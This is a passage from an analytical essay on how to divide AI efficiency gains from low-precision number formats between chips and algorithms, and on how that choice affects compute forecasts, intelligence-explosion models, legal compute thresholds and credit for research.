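New kernel software complicates a third comparison, which uses MiniMax-M2.5, a model with 230 billion parameters. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H100 FP8 on MiniMax-M2.5* reports an 8.2-fold gain in performance per dollar at 110 tokens per second per user. It attributes a factor of 2.94 to moving from the H100 to the B200 in FP8 and a factor of 2.77 to switching to NVFP4.

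The chips' specifications do not support a hardware step that large. Per dollar, the B200 has 1.51 times the H100's FP8 speed and 1.59 times its memory bandwidth, and even the higher figure leaves a factor of 1.85 unexplained. SemiAnalysis attributes this excess to a kernel that vLLM added in March 2026 for mixture-of-experts models on Blackwell. Some of it may instead come from using fewer chips, since the H100 tests used eight and most of the FP8 tests on the B200 used two.

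SemiAnalysis also says that the same kernel made the 2.77x gain from NVFP4 possible, so the kernel helps explain both steps. A fair Shapley split would treat it as a separate factor, alongside the chip and the format. This gives eight combinations, of which SemiAnalysis timed three.

#### One model's grid and another's

A complete grid describes only the model and workload behind it. On the B200, SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B · B200 · Precision Comparison* finds four-bit serving 35 per cent faster than FP8 at 76 tokens a second per user and 13 per cent faster at 108. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · B200 · Precision Comparison* finds four-bit serving 3.55 times as fast as FP8 at 73 tokens a second and 2.18 times as fast at 136. Both gains for DeepSeek R1 exceed the doubling in peak speed from FP8 to NVFP4, so they probably also reflect differences in software or in the number of chips. Applying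 the interaction term from the Llama page to DeepSeek R1 would miss most of the gain, and applying DeepSeek R1's to Llama would overestimate the saving.

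## Which division suits which question

People usually divide a joint gain to answer another question, and that question often determines which situations to compare. Take the developer whose new chip has the same price and FP16 speed as the old one, and whose training costs fell by a factor of 1.3 once its engineers got FP8 to work. How much credit the engineers' method deserves depends on the question.

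| Question | Comparison | Credit for the method |
|---|---|---|
| How much effective compute will a budget buy? | Old chip and old method with new chip and new method | Any share, if the factors multiply to 1.3 |
| How far can software improve on chips a company already owns? | Old and new method on the same chips | 1.3 if the company already owns the new chip, otherwise 1 |
| Does a training run cross a legal threshold? | The run's operation count with a fixed number | None, because the method does not reduce the count |
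| How much progress does research effort buy? | The outcome with and without a team's work | Depends on which team did the work |

### Forecasting effective compute

A forecaster of effective compute compares what a budget buys now with what it will buy later, when both chips and methods have changed. The comparison doesn't depend on how the new chip would have performed with the old method, so any division of the gain between hardware and algorithms gives the right total if the forecaster uses it consistently.

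*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the effects of very rapid AI progress, estimates that physical training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. At those rates, every tenfold increase in compute comes with a 5.4-fold gain in efficiency. The paper applies this ratio to the next decade, projecting that a 10,000-fold increase in physical compute would bring an efficiency gain of about 835-fold. If both rates are measured in operations, a switch to FP8 counts as growth in physical compute, so the forecast includes it only once.

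If another forecaster counts low precision as an algorithmic gain, and so moves 8 per cent a year from compute growth to algorithmic efficiency, the rates become 4.17 for compute and 3.24 for algorithms. Their product is still 13.5, but the efficiency gain that accompanies a 10,000-fold increase in compute rises to almost 2,000-fold. The forecast is then 2.4 times too high unless the forecaster also removes the low-precision gains from the 10,000-fold figure.

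Changes to lower-precision number formats also have to stop at some point. Del Sozzo and colleagues' FP16 trend of 41 per cent a year would give a 31-fold gain over ten years, or about 8.6-fold without the one-time gain from native FP16 and tensor cores. A forecaster can start from the lower figure and multiply it by a separate, capped factor for the format changes that still seem likely.

*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) recommends something similar. It keeps the unit of compute fixed and treats lower precision as a gain in how much of that compute a chip delivers per joule and per second. If quantization changed the unit, the measurements would no longer show these engineering gains. Keeping the unit fixed seems best for forecasting, because it keeps the finite part of the trend visible.

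The label matters more in models that give hardware and software different limits. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, caps software efficiency at between 50 times and 100 million times its level at the start of 2025. If the modeller counts a fourfold gain from lower precision as software, it uses up 35 per cent of the remaining room for software gains, on a logarithmic scale, at the lower cap and 8 per cent at the higher one. Counting the gain as hardware uses up none of that room.

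### Progress on chips already installed

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems that do AI research improve their own software so quickly that progress accelerates without new hardware. Researchers who study this hold the stock of chips fixed, so they count only the gains that installed chips can achieve.

Hardware-specific gains differ from the gains people usually call algorithmic because they depend on which chips a company owns. NVIDIA's H100 had FP8 circuits in 2022, but DeepSeek's recipe for training a very large model in FP8 appeared only in December 2024, with DeepSeek-V3. For a company that had bought H100s in 2023 and was training in BF16, the recipe was a software gain. By Luo and colleagues' measurements, the gain was a factor of about 1.34, and it required no new hardware. A company that owned only A100s gained nothing, because those chips have no FP8 circuits.

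An operation count misses this gain, and a trend in peak FP8 speed dates it to 2022. The fixed-stock question leads to the same answer as the hardware-first rule, since the chip is already there when the method arrives. The fixed-stock question also excludes some gains that look like software. For example, NVIDIA's four-bit training recipe is useful to a company with Blackwell chips but not to one with only H100s, which lack four-bit circuits.

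#### How much installed chips have in reserve

The gain still available from number formats is the gap between what the installed circuits can do and what developers currently do with them. The gap looks small for training. By a rough calculation for Hu's runs, the best four-bit recipe had a net gain of 1.5 over BF16, only about 1.1 times the gain from FP8. The gap can be much larger for serving. On four Blackwell Ultra chips, the Beam model ran in NVFP4 at 3.75 times its FP8 throughput.

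Serving matters more here because automated researchers are models that a company runs, and more efficient serving lets it run more of them. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate that software efficiency doubles about every six months. At that rate, a factor of 3.75 equals about eleven months of ordinary progress. A company that already serves its models in four bits has already made most of this gain and cannot repeat it on a fixed stock of chips.

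Even so, the reserve is a factor of 3.75, only a little over half an order of magnitude. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI has fully automated AI research.

#### What the main papers assume

Eth and Davidson define software as basically everything except raw hardware, and list quantization among the algorithmic improvements that make models cheaper to run. Their evidence on running costs includes an informal estimate that the cost of running a model of given quality halves every 3.6 months, but they note that this also reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They average it with about eight months for training efficiency to get their six-month estimate. Some of the measured gain therefore needed new chips, and a scenario with fixed hardware should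 leave that part out.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts more efficient training and inference "on existing hardware" as software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed for a given capability, and holds compute fixed in its basic model. Its simple example is the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss, which it says algorithmic progress cut 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Switching to FP8 shortens training time without reducing the number of operations, so it counts as algorithmic progress only if "compute" means chip time rather than operations.

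Holding compute constant is ambiguous in the same way, because it can mean a constant number of chips or a constant number of operations per second. In Davidson and Houlden's model, research input depends about equally on cognitive labour, which AI systems supply, and on compute for experiments, which stays constant. If a format change lets the AI systems run 1.34 times faster on the same chips and has no other effect, research input rises by a factor of √1.34, or about 1.16. If the experiments also use the new format and run 1.34 times faster, research input rises by the full factor of 1.34.

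The choice of division matters most if researchers, human or AI, cannot easily make up for a shortage of compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that more AI labour alone then cannot produce an explosion unless each improvement makes the next one easier to find. A gain from a new format would relieve the shortage once. It might not relieve it at all if useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs, because the new format would make those runs bigger too.

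#### Returns to research on a fixed stock

Most of this debate is about the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. Researchers have to estimate r from past decades, when chips kept improving.

Davidson and Houlden start from an r of 1.4 for image classifiers. They raise it to 4 to allow for more capable models and better post-training, then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing. They lower it again to 1.7 because researchers may have been collecting easy gains at each new scale of hardware, basing the size of this reduction on the ratio between two doubling times for efficiency on images, 9 months and 16 months. Finally, they lower r to 1.2 to account for returns that worsen over time.

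The argument about scale also applies to number formats. Each chip generation has brought new circuits, which gave programmers a new set of easy gains. A fixed stock of chips would bring no more of either. Chan and colleagues argue more generally that estimates from a period of rapid compute growth are biased upward, and Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gains they measured in language model training require ever more compute.

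One recent estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), can be used to check how much the treatment of precision matters. Tadepalli separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the efficiency with which it does them, and finds that both have to improve fast enough. The efficiency condition is the closer of the two, with r at 1.07. Tadepalli calculates r by dividing growth in efficiency by growth in research staff, which is 0.86 on a logarithmic scale. Half the weight in the efficiency growth figure goes to the price-based residual of about 3.2-fold a year from Gundlach and colleagues, which includes quantization. The other half is split equally between three estimates from training.

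| Treatment of the price-based residual | Residual per year | r for efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| As Tadepalli uses it | 3.2 | 1.07 |
| Hardware trend applied correctly (1.3 a year) | 3.5 | 1.12 |
| Without a 19 per cent yearly gain from precision | 2.7 | 0.97 |
| Without a full switch from FP8 to four bits | 2.1 | 0.81 |

The last row subtracts the largest contribution that a switch to four-bit weights could have made over the period of the price data. A modest correction for precision is enough to move r from just above 1 to just below it. This shouldn't change anyone's mind much, since Tadepalli's 95 per cent interval for r runs from 0.45 to 2.52, and Tadepalli already describes the condition as on a knife-edge. But it means the central estimate can't support a claim that efficiency gains alone would meet the condition.

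Precision gains should come out of the numerator for two reasons. NVFP4 arithmetic needs circuits that older chips lack, so a company with older chips can't get that gain. Four-bit weights do work on older chips, so they count as progress on a fixed stock of chips, but a company can switch to them only once. Tadepalli's condition is about whether growth sustains itself, so the growth rate should exclude one-time gains.

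Better data on efficiency progress would help. Tadepalli estimates that knowing its rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) considers asking AI companies to report how much compute they need to reach a given level of performance, but notes that this wouldn't distinguish better algorithms from better data or larger training runs. A company could at least separate out the effect of the chips by running each year's software on the same type of chip and reporting the time as well as the operations.

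### Legal thresholds

The EU AI Act's threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26. Neither the EU definition nor California's mentions bits.

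The EU definition refers only to floating-point numbers. On a plain reading, California's definition covers a multiplication of two INT8 numbers and the EU's does not. So far this hardly matters, because large developers train in floating-point formats, and FP8 and NVFP4 both count as floating-point.

Changing the number format does not change how many operations a given training run uses, but it does change how many operations a given budget buys. The table assumes that an H100 costs $3 an hour and reaches 40 per cent of its FP16 peak in BF16, and that FP8 training is 1.36 times as fast as BF16 training.

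| Format | Cost of 10^25 operations | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations for $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | $21 million | $210 million | 0.95 × 10^25 |
| FP8 | $15.5 million | $155 million | 1.29 × 10^25 |

A developer with $20 million stays just below the EU threshold in BF16 but goes well over it in FP8, where the same money would buy 1.9 × 10^25 operations if training reached the full peak gain. Low precision therefore cannot help a developer avoid the threshold, and each narrower format that becomes usable lets more developers reach it.

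Whether this is a flaw depends on the threshold's purpose. If legislators want a rough proxy for capability, a plain count works well for FP8, because an FP8 operation is worth about 98 per cent of a BF16 one. The count somewhat overstates capability for four-bit training, since by the same rough conversion an operation in Hu's standard NVFP4 run was worth about four fifths of a BF16 one. If legislators meant the threshold to identify companies with very large budgets, the fall in cost is a problem, although better hardware causes the same drift.

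Weighting operations by their bits would make the threshold a worse proxy for capability. A developer at the limit of 10^26 operations in BF16 could switch to FP8, perform 2 × 10^26 operations and still have the same weighted total. The resulting model would be as good as one trained with almost 2 × 10^26 operations in BF16.

Weighting operations by bits makes more sense in US export rules, which do it through Total Processing Performance. An official deciding on a sale doesn't know what the buyer will run, so the rule has to rate the chip rather than the workload. Counting operations in each chip's fastest format would rate a GB300 at 7.6 times an H100, mostly because of a four-bit mode that helps only some buyers. Weighted by bits, the ratio is 3.8. The drawback is that the rating doesn't change when methods improve. An H100 had the same rating in 2022, when hardly anyone could train well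 in FP8, as it did after DeepSeek's recipe made the chip considerably more useful for training.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses a case where the method matters a great deal. If countries agreed to limit training runs, a data centre could keep a register of what its chips do, and inspectors could check that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. The number of hours such a run needs depends on the number format. On the assumptions above, 10^25 operations take about 7 million H100-hours in BF16 and 5.2 million in FP8. At the full FP8 peak, which no real run reaches, they take 1.4 million.

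A cautious inspector would use the lowest figure, which means assuming the other side already has the best possible method. This amounts to the method-first rule, which credits the whole joint gain to the chip. Regulators who estimate a run's compute from chips and dates face a milder version of the problem. Erben and colleagues call for standard estimation methods. A standard would need to specify which format's peak speed to use. California could review such questions regularly, since SB 53 requires an annual assessment by the state's Department of Technology, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

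### Crediting the people who did the work

Someone who wants to know what research effort achieves might credit a gain to whoever produced it. This doesn't separate chips from methods, because one company can work on both. NVIDIA's staff designed Blackwell's four-bit circuits, published the NVFP4 training recipe, and wrote the standard library that runs it, so NVIDIA gets most of the credit for four-bit training, including the part that looks algorithmic. DeepSeek gets the credit for its FP8 recipe, although the recipe would have been useless without NVIDIA's circuits.

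The best argument for this approach is that a measure of research productivity should compare a group's output with the same group's effort. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, 20 of whom work on low precision. In one year the other 80 halve the number of operations needed for a given result, and the 20 make training 1.3 times faster. The full gain is a factor of 2.6, or 1.38 doublings. An operation count includes only one doubling, so dividing it by all 100 researchers understates the laboratory's productivity by more than a quarter.

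The mismatch distorts estimates of r less directly, because r depends on growth rates. If low-precision work always took up a fifth of the staff, the research input would grow at the same rate with or without those people, and only the missing output would affect the estimate. Chan and colleagues similarly point out that leaving a neighbouring field out of a count of researchers biases the estimate unless its staff grows as fast as the rest.

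#### DeepSeek and Chinese chips

It can be hard to tell whose work produced a gain. On 21 August 2025, DeepSeek released V3.1, an update of its V3 model, and said its parameters used a "UE8M0 FP8" scale. In a comment under the announcement, the company said this format was for the soon-to-be-released next generation of Chinese chips. Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring* reports that more than 2,800 Chinese stocks rose the next day. Fortune (2025) described the move as a way to rely less on NVIDIA while US export controls made NVIDIA's chips harder to get.

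UE8M0 is a format for the scale factors of FP8 blocks. It has eight exponent bits, no mantissa and no sign, so it can represent only powers of two. As with MXFP4, this often leaves part of the range unused, and more small values round to zero. But dividing by a power of two only changes a number's exponent, which takes a much simpler circuit than a full multiplication.

DeepSeek had thus accepted a slightly cruder method to suit particular hardware. The change probably brought little or no speedup on the NVIDIA chips it already owned, because they had no special circuits for such factors, so it was worth almost nothing at the time by the fixed-stock standard. By the standard of effort, DeepSeek deserves part of the credit for any gains the change later brought on the new chips.

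Chipmakers may also deserve some of the credit, or DeepSeek may have influenced their designs. Jiang, in *DeepSeek’s ‘UE8M0 FP8’ innovation seen as boost for China’s AI self-sufficiency*, reports that DeepSeek did not name a vendor, and that analysts saw a new level of coordination between Chinese model developers and hardware makers. On this account, DeepSeek fitted its method to chips that others had designed. Trivium China's *DeepSeek nudges Chinese chipmakers on FP8 support* (2025) treats DeepSeek's comment as a push for chipmakers to support the format, and suggests that investors had misunderstood it. On this account, DeepSeek's choice of method helped to shape the chips.

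#### Problems with measuring effort

Research effort is difficult to count even where the facts are clear. Tadepalli's figure for growth in research staff comes mainly from OpenAI's headcount, which has grown about 2.3-fold a year, and it gives an r of 1.07. Tadepalli also mentions that research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only about 23 per cent a year, which would raise r to about 4.4. Counting compute for experiments as a research input would instead lower r from 1.07 to 0.8. The rise to 4.4 is far larger than any effect of precision, and the fall to 0.8 is about the same size as the largest precision correction in the table. OpenAI's headcount also leaves out the chip designers at NVIDIA, whose circuits made part of the efficiency gain possible.

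Credit by effort also runs into the problem it was meant to solve. The developer in the opening example needed both the chip designers and its own engineers to save anything. Each team can therefore claim the whole factor of 1.3, so dividing the credit still requires a rule such as the Shapley split, which gives each team a factor of 1.14.

A company deciding how many engineers to hire probably needs to know how much it would save by getting the gain sooner, not the total credit. The chip is already on the market, and other teams would get FP8 working eventually, so extra engineers mostly bring the gain forward. If a company spends $100 million a year on training and a larger team gets FP8 working a year earlier, the company saves about $23 million, which it can compare with the cost of the team.
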